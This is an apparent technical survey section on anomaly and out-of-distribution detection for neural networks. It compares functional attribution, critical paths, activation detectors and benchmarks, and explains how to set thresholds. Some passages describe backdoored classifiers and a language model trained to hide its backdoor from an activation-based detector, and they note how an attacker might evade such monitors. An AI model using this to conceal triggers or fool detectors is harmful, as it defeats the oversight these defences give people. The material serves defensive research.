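Empirical researchers have proceeded without a definition of "reasons". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* presents this empirical work as a complement to the theory. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani replace the explanation with a set of trusted examples. They test whether small changes to the network's parameters affect a new input in the same way as they affect trusted inputs. If the network uses the same fur detector to classify two images of dogs, damaging that detector should increase the loss on both.

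The method has four steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs and divide them into a sampling set and a reference set. Label every input, including the new ones, with the network's own prediction $\hat y$, so the method needs no true labels.
2. Starting from the trained parameters $w^*$, draw a sequence of nearby parameters from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto e^{-\beta L(w)} \, \mathcal{N}(w;\, w^*, \gamma^{-1} I)$$

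where $L$ is the loss on the sampling set. Each draw takes a step that reduces this loss, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$. A larger $\beta$ gives the loss more weight, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the draws closer to $w^*$.

3. At each draw, record the loss $\ell(x, \hat y; w)$ on every reference and test input. This gives each input a list of losses, called a trace.
4. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the test input's trace and each reference trace. The basic score is the average over the reference set $D_T$:

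$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|D_T|} \sum_{z \in D_T} \rho(\ell_x, \ell_z)$$

A low score suggests that the output was not produced in the usual way. For classifiers, a variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, because a normal dog image needs to resemble only the trusted dog images.

Suppose four draws produce these losses:

| Input | Losses at the four draws | Correlation with the trusted dog |
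|---|---|---|
| Trusted dog | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 |
| Ordinary dog | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 1 |
| Dog recognized by grass | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 |

The ordinary dog's losses are twice as large as the trusted dog's but rise and fall with them. Correlation ignores this difference in scale, which is useful because anomalous inputs tend to have highly variable losses that can dominate a covariance. But the extra variability is also evidence of an anomaly, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested the concordance correlation coefficient, which penalizes differences in mean and variance. It would give the ordinary dog 0.4 instead of 1.

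### Where epistemic and mechanistic scores meet

Under a Laplace approximation, the sampled parameters follow a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the trusted loss. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the loss on $x$ with respect to the parameters. To first order,

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z) \approx g(x)^\top \Sigma \, g(z)$$

Setting $z = x$ gives the variance of one input's loss, $g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$. This has the same form as the last-layer epistemic variance $h(x)^\top \Sigma\, h(x)$, since the features are the gradient of the logit with respect to the last layer's weights. Epistemic variance thus measures how sensitive one input is to parameter changes, while functional attribution measures whether two inputs are sensitive to the *same* changes. (With $\Sigma$ equal to the identity, the covariance would be a plain product of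 gradients, like the kernel behind GradPCA.)

The two can disagree. For example, in a two-class network where only the last layer is uncertain, let the weight variances for its two features be 0.01 and 1. If all the inputs below have the same predicted class, the correlations are as follows.

| Test input's features | Logit variance | Correlation with trusted input (2, 0) | Correlation with trusted input (0, 1) |
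|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The last input has the lowest variance, so an epistemic detector would accept it. But functional attribution would flag it if the only trusted input were (2, 0), because the two inputs depend on different weights. The second input has high variance, but functional attribution would accept it if the only trusted input were (0, 1).

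In this small example, the correlation depends only on the directions of the feature vectors, so functional attribution is just another feature-based score. It can add new information only if it includes the parameters of earlier layers. The sampled networks can also be used to compute an epistemic score with little extra computation, although $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine how much they disagree.

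### Why abnormal routes might show up

The eigenvectors of $H$ divide parameter changes into sharp directions, where a small change greatly affects the trusted loss, and flat directions, where it hardly matters. If $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along direction $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient's component along it, then

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z) \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i(x)\, g_i(z)}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

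Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must lie mainly in flat directions, because otherwise it would noticeably disturb performance on normal inputs. Trusted inputs have gradients mainly in sharp directions. If the mechanism lay only in flat directions and these gradients only in sharp ones, every term in the sum would be zero, and so would the correlation.

Real gradients overlap, and the formula gives more weight to overlap in flat directions. With $\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, a direction with no curvature counts 11 times as much as one with a curvature of 1,000. Under the simplifying assumption that all gradient components have matching signs, detection works if

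$$R^2 A > 1$$

Here $R$ is the trusted inputs' weighted overlap with normal inputs divided by their weighted overlap with anomalous inputs. $A$ is the weighted size of the anomalous gradients divided by the weighted size of the normal gradients, with all gradients first scaled to the same length.

To check this, they trained a network with about 12,500 parameters on small images of digits, then added a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network give images with a trigger pattern a label chosen by an attacker. The outputs for triggered images were therefore known to be produced abnormally. Capturing 90% of the squared length of the gradients took 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for triggered ones.

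That supports the geometric picture, but $R^2A$ was only 1.15. Since the ratio of the two correlations is the square root of this number, the predicted correlation with trusted inputs was about 7% higher for normal images than for triggered ones. The signs of the gradient components also agreed more often for normal images. The calculation leaves this out, but it may account for much of the method's success. The Laplace approximation is also not strictly valid for real networks, because their curvature matrices are singular.

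The argument also does not apply to every OOD input. A backdoor can occupy flat directions because normal inputs do not use it. But a fox image that activates the usual fur and muzzle features depends on the same parameters as a dog image, so its loss may correlate strongly with the trusted losses.

### What the experiments found

The main vision test used ResNet-18 classifiers with planted backdoors, covering 25 combinations of attack and dataset. In each, the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating:

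$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + \max(0, \text{fall in attack success}) - \max(0, \text{fall in accuracy})}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 98% to 3% and accuracy by 4 percentage points scores 0.955.

Of the versions of functional attribution that score inputs one at a time, the best used concordance and kept the highest class average. It averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven competing defences. The advantage was small when detection was hardest, with only 0.1% of the training images altered by the attacker. The best averages were then 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the competing defences.

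These ratings are somewhat optimistic. Lyons Keenan and colleagues set the threshold for each detector that scores individual inputs, including their own, to the value that gave the highest rating on the test data, which a user could not do. The best version also varied by dataset. Ordinary correlation with class averages did better on CIFAR-10 (0.963 against 0.938) but much worse on Tiny ImageNet (0.831 against 0.914).

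#### The OOD benchmark

For OOD detection, they replaced the loss with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original output probabilities and those at the sampled parameters. This measures changes in the probabilities of all the classes, not only the predicted one. The table gives AUROCs on OpenOOD. "Online" means that the detector scores each input separately, and "offline" means that it also uses correlations among all the test inputs.

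| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |

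Despite using 2,000 parameter draws, the online version did worse than nearest neighbours in every column and worse than the maximum softmax probability in three of the four. The offline version did best on far OOD, but it could use similarities among the OOD images, which the competing scores could not. On near OOD, it did worse than all three simple scores. This may be because the network processes images of similar new classes much as it processes familiar ones, although the benchmark does not test that explanation.

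#### Costs and limits

With 2,000 draws, the method took about 0.12 seconds per image on an H100, a data-centre GPU. With 250 draws, it took about 0.015 seconds and gave similar results in one backdoor test. Testing an input that arrives later requires either a new sampling run or the saved parameters from the old one. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so 250 saved copies take roughly 11 GB at four bytes per parameter.

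Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a feature-based detector that needs little compute, then running their method only on the inputs it flags. The detector would need a low threshold for flagging inputs, since their method would not check the ones the detector accepts.

The trusted set can be small. On the same backdoor test, 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988 with class averages. But the user must trust how the network processed these images, and a correct label does not establish that. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Putting a different trigger in the trusted images had almost no effect. Similarly, if grass helped to produce the label for many of the trusted dogs, the detector will treat grass as a normal reason for "dog".

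The method's main advantage is that an attacker cannot defeat it just by making activations look normal. In one test on a language model trained to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector, functional attribution still had an AUROC of 1.000, while four activation-based detectors ranged from 0.365 to 0.910. The model was not trained to hide the backdoor from functional attribution, so an attacker who targeted functional attribution might do better.

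### Critical paths through a classifier

Following a few neurons from layer to layer takes less computation. Suppose an early neuron responds to fur and a late one to dogs in general. Both are active on images of familiar dogs. If only the late neuron is active, each neuron's value may be normal by itself, but the combination suggests that the network classified the image as a dog in an unusual way.

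Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into a detector. A path contains one neuron from each layer, or one channel's average activation if the layer is convolutional. Five layers of 100 neurons already offer 10 billion paths, so the method searches for useful ones:

1. For each class, choose a random path and record its activations on the training images of that class. Fit a boundary that encloses most of them as tightly as possible.
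2. Replace one randomly chosen neuron with another from the same layer and fit a new boundary. Keep the change if the path now catches more of a set of known anomalies while accepting 95% of normal inputs. Repeat many times.
3. Start again from other random paths until there are 21 for each class.
4. For a new input, score the paths of its predicted class. If they all agree, use the most extreme score. Otherwise, use the median score on the majority side.

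The table gives FPR95 for a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, with the best of six competing methods for each dataset.

| OOD data | Critical paths | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.8% | 9.7% |
| LSUN | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| iSUN | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 9.3% | 12.2% |

These are excellent results, but the search used Tiny ImageNet as its known anomalies, so the first row does not measure performance on unknown inputs. LSUN and iSUN, like Tiny ImageNet, contain natural photographs. The method's lead over the best competitor was smallest on the house numbers, which look least like the images used in the search.

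In Zhao and colleagues' adversarial tests, how well their paths detected an attack could depend heavily on which attack examples were used in the search for those paths. They compared their paths with decision paths, which an earlier method had selected for their role in the network's decisions, and scored both in the same way. When the search used examples of several attacks, their paths detected the CW attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.859 for the decision paths. Their AUROC fell to 0.849, slightly below that of the decision paths, when the search used only examples of a different attack.

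The name "critical path" can mislead, because the search selects neurons whose activations separate normal inputs from anomalies, without testing whether those neurons cause the output. A user could test this the same way as for the directions of a sparse autoencoder, by resetting the path's neurons to typical values and comparing the effect with that of resetting random neurons.

### No detector worked everywhere

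The broadest comparison so far is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with the first group of names, then tested whether the detectors could detect when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions with new names from both groups.

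The detectors used activations, sparse autoencoder codes or estimates of how much each internal component affected the answer. No detector was effective across all models and tasks. The table gives AUROCs across the detectors for four kinds of question.

| Questions | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
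| Subtraction | 0.919 | 1.000 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Part of the problem may be that normal behaviour also looked unfamiliar. In the population task, the correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions with normal names and for none of the hard ones. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the detectors still worked well on Mistral.

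Trying more detectors of the same kind helped little. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of another activation-based detector and at 0.99 with those of a detector based on sparse codes. The correlation with a detector based on the components' effects was only 0.60, but simply combining evidence from effects and activations did not improve performance.

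The choice of names also affected detection. In the original version of the task, "Alice" always marked normal behaviour and "Bob" the faulty rule, so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name. Adding more names made detection harder or no easier on every task but one. Functional attribution reached an AUROC of 1.000 on a similar arithmetic task, but with the original two names and no change in difficulty. Simple activation-based detectors also reached 1.000 on addition in the harder version, so functional attribution's score is little evidence that it would do better on the tasks where they failed.

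These experiments used language models, so they are only indirect evidence about image classifiers. A user can run a similar test by training copies of an image classifier with a planted shortcut, such as a coloured border that determines the label in some images. The detector should flag images that the network labels because of the border and accept images with a harmless border of another colour. Repeating the test with a second shortcut and a second architecture would show whether the result depends on the combination of the two, as it did for Llama and Mistral.

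## Compare detectors and set a threshold

A detector that works on one network can fail on another, so users need to compare candidates on the classifier they plan to deploy. They also need a threshold to decide which inputs to flag, because AUROC only measures how well a score ranks inputs.

### Run a fair comparison

Only the detector should change from one test to the next:

1. Use the same trained classifier and the same ID test inputs for every detector. An ensemble or any other detector that needs its own training may also change the classifier's accuracy, so report that too.
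2. Test several shifts at increasing distances and report each one separately. For a cat-dog classifier, these could be foxes, birds, cars and noise. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.70 on foxes and 1.00 on noise, and detector B has 0.80 and 0.88. A has the higher average, but B is better at catching foxes.
3. Choose percentiles, layers and other settings using ID data, or OOD data from a different source than the test sets.
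4. Train the classifier several times and compare the detectors run by run. Suppose A's AUROC exceeds B's by 2.0, 1.5, −0.5, 3.0 and 0.5 percentage points in five runs. The average lead is 1.3 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 3.0, so A may not be better at all.
5. Measure how well each detector separates OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs, and then from misclassified ones.

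The last step can change the conclusion. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. GRAM compares an input's activation statistics in many layers with those of ID data.

| Score | OOD against correctly classified ID | OOD against misclassified ID | Misclassified ID against correctly classified ID |
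|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

On images that the classifier labels correctly, the maximum softmax probability does slightly better than the other two. It falls behind overall only because it also gives low values to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. These low values make it worse at detecting new classes but better at detecting likely errors. GRAM has the opposite trade-off, since it is no better than chance at finding errors on familiar images.

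### What the main benchmarks correct

OpenOOD mainly makes comparisons between detectors more consistent by running them on the same datasets in one open-source framework. In its results, the best detector changes from one benchmark to another. But a shared framework cannot fix faults in the datasets themselves.

One such fault is contamination, where an OOD dataset contains objects from the known classes. Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD set show known classes. Even a perfect detector would score these images like ID images, so its measured AUROC would be about 0.90 and its FPR95 about 19%. A worse detector that flagged objects from known classes shown in an unusual style could appear to beat it.

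Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a manually inspected alternative to contaminated datasets such as SPECIES. However, its images come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector might respond to differences in how people collected the photographs.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) also tried to remove that covariate shift. They took their OOD images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the standard thousand classes come, so the in-distribution and OOD images were collected the same way. However, many of the extra classes overlap with the standard ones. For example, an earlier dataset treated "pastry dough" as new although "dough" is a known class. Other pairs have different names but nearly identical pictures, such as "violin" and "viola", or "scuba diver" and "aqualung".

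They removed ambiguous classes in four stages:

1. Remove the thousand known classes, along with every broader or narrower category in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's labels.
2. Remove all organisms, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. It doesn't list "cattle" under "herbivore", for instance.
3. Remove classes that the classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. If a classifier knows only dogs and vehicles, it may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and then a cat is arguably a new kind of known animal.
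4. Inspect the remaining classes by hand for look-alikes, then check the individual images for wrong labels.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because of the second stage, the dataset can't be used to test whether a detector detects a new animal. A user who cares about foxes still needs NINCO or a similar dataset.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on the cleaner data with 13 network architectures and found that the newer detectors hardly improved on the maximum softmax probability at recognizing new classes. The newer detectors also responded more strongly to artistic renditions of known classes than to new classes, even when both sets of images were equally far from ImageNet in an independent network's feature space. Zooming one photograph of an ostrich left the predicted label unchanged but moved the image 38.4% down the ViM ranking and 39.6% down the ReAct ranking, towards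 the out-of-distribution end.

They attribute the newer detectors' gains on earlier benchmarks to flagging fewer misclassified ID images, not to catching more OOD ones. This is consistent with Krumpl and colleagues' results. All nine detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so the finding does not cover later methods such as Mahalanobis++.

### Which scores lead on which networks

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet, with five runs for each combination of network and training method.

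The OOD datasets were graded by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space, then clustered into near, mid and far groups. A dataset's group therefore depends on the training data. For example, a dataset of house numbers is mid for CIFAR but far for Tiny ImageNet.

Their main measure is the share of inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, averaged over all thresholds. For OOD detection, they left out misclassified ID images, so flagging them did not improve a score's result. They then ranked the scores and used statistical tests to find those they could not distinguish from the best. The table shows the scores that appeared most consistently in these leading groups.

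| What to detect | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | GEN, maximum softmax probability | GEN, maximum softmax probability |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent leader |
| Mid OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

GEN is a generalized entropy of the label probabilities. CTM measures how closely the direction of the features matches the direction typical of a class, and fDBD measures the features' distance from the classifier's decision boundaries. NNGuide adjusts a confidence score according to how similar the features are to nearby training features. The reconstruction and residual scores measure the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data. pNML estimates how much better a learner could have predicted the input's label if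 it had known the label in advance.

The agreement in the first row is strong evidence that users who want to catch errors on familiar images should start with a simple probability score. The near OOD row is less useful for new classes that closely resemble the known ones, because the OOD data were scenes, textures and house numbers, with no held-out classes from the training collections. "Near" means only the nearest of these.

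FPR95 gave similar results to the main measure. In 83% of the 48 OOD comparisons, the score that led on the main measure was also among the leaders on FPR95. But the leading group grew from an average of 2.5 scores on the main measure to 4.1 on FPR95, so FPR95 separates good detectors less clearly.

The study ran every network without dropout at prediction time, so its rankings do not include Monte Carlo dropout. In the *probly* benchmark, dropout hurt near-OOD detection more on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, than on ImageNet, which has a thousand. But the two tests also used different architectures, image sizes and OOD data, so the number of classes may not explain the difference.

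#### What neural collapse explains

VGG-13 is much closer to neural collapse than the transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured one sign of collapse, the mismatch between class means and weight vectors, which is zero when the two align perfectly. The mismatch was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer.

This suggests why the best score differs between networks. In a collapsed network, the features of familiar inputs point almost exactly in their class's direction, so a deviation in angle helps identify unfamiliar inputs. When collapse is weaker, the features of familiar inputs vary more within each class, which favors a score fitted to the main directions of that variation.

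Detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar collapse measurements, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. This relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy on ID data. It is still only a correlation, because the study did not vary the degree of collapse while keeping everything else fixed. The transformer and VGG-13, for example, also differ in pretraining. Harun and colleagues did control collapse during training, and found that stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the network generalize less well to OOD data.

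They also used eight collapse measurements to predict which detectors would do well on a new network, without any OOD data for that network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13, applied it to ResNet-18, and compared the best detector on its shortlist with CTM, the best single fixed choice. The shortlisted detector's gap to the best possible detector was smaller than CTM's by 55% for near OOD and 80% for far OOD.

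Part of this gain comes from having a shortlist, because the comparison assumes that the user picks the best detector on it, and a typical shortlist contained about eight of the 22 detectors. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was about 36% for near OOD and 65% for far OOD. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists did about as well as shortlists based on the measurements. The measurements can therefore narrow the choice for ordinary convolutional networks, but the user still needs test data to make the final choice.

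### How training changes the ranking

Even with a fixed architecture, the best detector depends on how the network was trained. In Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks, average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 training recipe. Above that level, detection declined slightly, but the rank correlation was only −0.08, so higher accuracy does not reliably help or harm detection there.

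Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The distance of the OOD data explained 34%, and the pairing of network and detector explained 21%, more than either the network or the detector alone. When they left out near-OOD data, on which all the detectors perform poorly, the pairing explained 33%.

One reason is that many detectors suit the original training recipe. ReAct, ASH and SCALE reach their best or nearly best results on the baseline network, where researchers usually develop and test them. Newer recipes change the activation patterns that these detectors use. SCALE still had the best average rank across all the networks, 5.2 out of 21, so a specialized detector can be a good choice if it suits the network. GRAM's average rank was 6.5, but its AUROC stayed within a narrower range. For heavily regularized networks, Krumpl and colleagues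 recommend distances or feature statistics over scores that depend on particular activation sizes.

Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, shows how sharply a recipe can change the order. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it and averaged AUROC over six OOD datasets. Mixup raised classification accuracy from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered detection with all three basic logit scores:

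| Score | Ordinary training | With Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.934 | 0.878 |
| Maximum logit | 0.944 | 0.866 |
| Energy | 0.945 | 0.835 |

Energy dropped from first to last place, probably because blended labels discourage very large logits on familiar images, which removes part of the signal that energy uses.

### New datasets and held-out classes

Open-set recognition has almost the same task as OOD detection. Its researchers train a classifier on some classes of a dataset and test whether it can reject the others, which involves mostly semantic shift. OOD researchers usually take the unfamiliar images from different datasets, which mixes semantic with covariate shift.

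Wang and colleagues tested methods from OOD detection and open-set recognition on small-scale benchmarks from both fields. With ordinary training, the maximum softmax probability averaged 0.934 on the OOD tests and 0.889 on the open-set tests. The maximum logit averaged 0.944 and 0.903, and energy averaged 0.945 and 0.903. The held-out classes in the open-set tests were harder to detect. The maximum logit and energy, which keep the overall activation level, scored highest on both kinds of test.

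The network's activations are consistent with this difference. Images from held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced nearly the same early-layer activations as familiar images and differed only in later layers. House numbers already produced different activations in the early layers, so a detector can flag them without using any information about the object.

Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on example outliers, raised the averages for the maximum logit to 0.986 and 0.936. But this advantage disappeared on larger problems. For a bird species classifier, AUROC on the easier set of new species was 0.883 with ordinary training. It fell to 0.792 with photographs of places as the outliers, and to 0.752 with a broad sample of 15 million web images.

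Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large benchmarks to overlap between the training outliers and the test images. On the small benchmarks, the nearest neighbours of an OOD test image usually came from the outlier collection, but this was not consistently true on the large ones. Performance fell as the distance between the outliers and the test images grew. A detector trained with outlier exposure may therefore score near-perfectly only because the outliers resembled the test data.

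### What each kind of detector requires

Some detectors need data or computation that a user does not have, so the choice depends on more than accuracy. The table assumes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and four bytes per stored number. Its memory column excludes the classifier itself.

| Kind of detector | Classifier training | Reference data | Passes per input | Gradients | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
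| Softmax, logit and energy scores | None | Only for the threshold | 1 | No | Almost none |
| ReAct and RAS | None | ID features | 1 | No | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis scores | None | Labelled ID features | 1 | No | 25 MB |
| ViM and NECO | None | ID features | 1 | No | Up to 17 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | None | ID features, kept in use | 1, plus a search | No | 10 GB for all training images |
| GradPCA | None | Labelled ID gradients | 1, plus a backward pass | Yes | Up to 100 GB with all parameters |
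| Sparse autoencoder | None, but a second network needs training | ID activations | 1 | No | 130 MB with 7,680 directions |
| Last-layer Laplace | None | ID features | 1 | No | 21 MB |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run with dropout | Only for the threshold | Often 10 to 100 | No | Almost none |
| Deep ensemble of ten | Ten runs | Only for the threshold | 10 | No | 0.9 GB |
| Functional attribution | None | Trusted inputs | 250 or more | To sample parameters | 26 GB for 250 saved copies |

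Users can reduce the largest resource requirements. A nearest-neighbour detector can keep only a sample of the training features, and GradPCA can use the gradients of only a few layers. Both changes can affect accuracy, so the comparison should use the version that will run in practice.

A user who has only a model's output probabilities is limited to softmax scores. With access to the weights and a few thousand ID images, the user can run most of the detectors in the table. The distance and subspace scores add very little computation to an ordinary prediction.

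### Set the threshold from held-out data

Setting a threshold requires ID inputs that were not used to train the classifier or fit the detector. These held-out inputs should also come from the same cameras, places and users as the deployment inputs.

Suppose higher scores are more suspicious and the user wants to flag 5% of ID inputs. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the threshold is the 50th highest score. Another sample of 1,000 would give a slightly different threshold, so the true rate of false alarms will not be exactly 5%:

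| Held-out ID inputs | Inputs at or above the threshold | Likely range of the true false alarm rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A user who must keep false alarms below 5% needs a safety margin. If the true rate at a threshold is 5%, the number of flagged inputs among 1,000 follows a binomial distribution with an average of 50 and is below 39 less than 5% of the time. Placing the threshold at the 39th highest score instead of the 50th therefore gives at least 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%.

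*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) uses the same kind of binomial bound in an algorithm that searches for a suitable threshold. The algorithm divides the permitted chance of error among the steps of the search, so that the bounds for all the thresholds it tries hold simultaneously.

These calculations assume independent inputs. A thousand consecutive video frames may show only a few distinct scenes and therefore contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs. One class can also have a much higher rate than the overall 5%. If 2% of ID inputs are horses and the detector flags 60% of the horses, they add only 1.2 percentage points to the overall rate. Checking the rate for each class can reveal such problems.

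The share of OOD inputs caught also has sampling error. If a detector catches 40 of 100 OOD test inputs, the true rate for inputs of that kind could plausibly be between 30% and 50%. The rate may be quite different for another kind of OOD input, and ID data alone can't show whether it is.

### Most flags can be wrong

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $r$ the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

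$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector catches 40% of them, and it flags 5% of ID inputs. Here is what happens to 10,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| ID | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 flags (about 7.5%) are correct. Among the accepted inputs, the OOD share has fallen from 1% to 0.63%. AUROC and FPR95 do not reflect this, because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are.

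If 10% of inputs were OOD, 47% of the same detector's flags would be correct, a much larger share. A stricter threshold can also raise this share when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs were OOD and the detector flagged only 1% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs, about 17% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss twenty more OOD inputs in every 10,000 inputs.

Users rarely know $\pi$ in advance. In principle they can estimate it from the share of inputs that the detector flags, which equals $f + \pi(r-f)$. In the example this share is 5.35%, compared with 5% if no inputs were OOD. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the uncertainty in $f$ alone is several times larger than this difference. Users can get a better estimate by having a person check a random sample of inputs, including some that the detector accepted.

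### Test a window of inputs

A sudden rise in flags can be strong evidence that conditions have changed, even though a single flag is weak evidence. Suppose a detector normally flags 5% of inputs, and an alarm sounds whenever it flags at least 11 of the last 100. If nothing has changed and the inputs are independent, the alarm sounds in about 1% of windows. If half the inputs become OOD and the detector flags 40% of those, the expected number of flags rises from 5 to 22.5, and the alarm sounds in more than 99% of windows.

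A window test is much less useful for rare OOD inputs. If 1% of inputs are OOD, even a window of 10,000 inputs would average only 535 flags instead of 500, while chance typically moves the count by about 22. The test also doesn't identify which inputs are OOD.

More powerful tests use the scores or probabilities themselves. A standard one uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the distribution of each class's probability in the window with that on reference data. It runs one test per class, so it divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of classes.

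Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead choose ten thresholds on the entropy of the predictions, which accept from about 10% to nearly all ID inputs. For each threshold, they compute a lower bound on the share of ID inputs it should accept. They then add up how far the accepted shares in the window fall below these bounds.

The tests used windows with several kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and new objects. With a ResNet-50, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had an AUROC of 0.61 for windows of 10 images, 0.87 for 50 and 0.99 for 500. A simple comparison of average softmax confidence had AUROCs of 0.56, 0.71 and 0.87 for the same window sizes. The ten-threshold method exceeded 0.90 with windows of 50 on all three networks tested.

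It is also faster because it stores only the ten thresholds and their bounds, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the reference data again for every window. With a million reference inputs, one test took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

However, the ten-threshold method raises an alarm only when the network becomes less confident, so it would miss a shift that makes the network more confident, as some unfamiliar inputs do. The bounds also apply to the long-run share of accepted inputs, so a small window of ordinary inputs can fall below them by chance. Before relying on the alarm, a user should run it on many windows of held-out ID data and count the false alarms.

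### Choose what happens after a flag

A flag is useful only if the system acts on it. The system can *abstain*, which means returning no label, as when a food classifier outputs "not recognized" instead of the name of a dish. Abstaining suits cases where a missing answer does little harm.

*Escalating* means sending the input to a person or a more expensive system. In the base-rate example, a reviewer would look at 535 inputs to find 40 that are OOD, or about 13 reviews for each OOD input. If review corrects the classifier's mistakes, escalating is worthwhile when an uncorrected OOD input costs more than those 13 reviews. Reviews may be worth more than this if the detector also tends to flag familiar inputs that the classifier mislabels, as softmax scores do.

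A *cautious default* is an action that is safe whatever the input is, such as slowing a vehicle down. It is the natural choice when there is no time for review, but frequent false alarms make it disruptive. A car that slowed down for 5% of ordinary video frames would be almost unusable. Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces these interruptions but adds a short delay, and it helps less when neighbouring frames share the same false alarm, as they often do.

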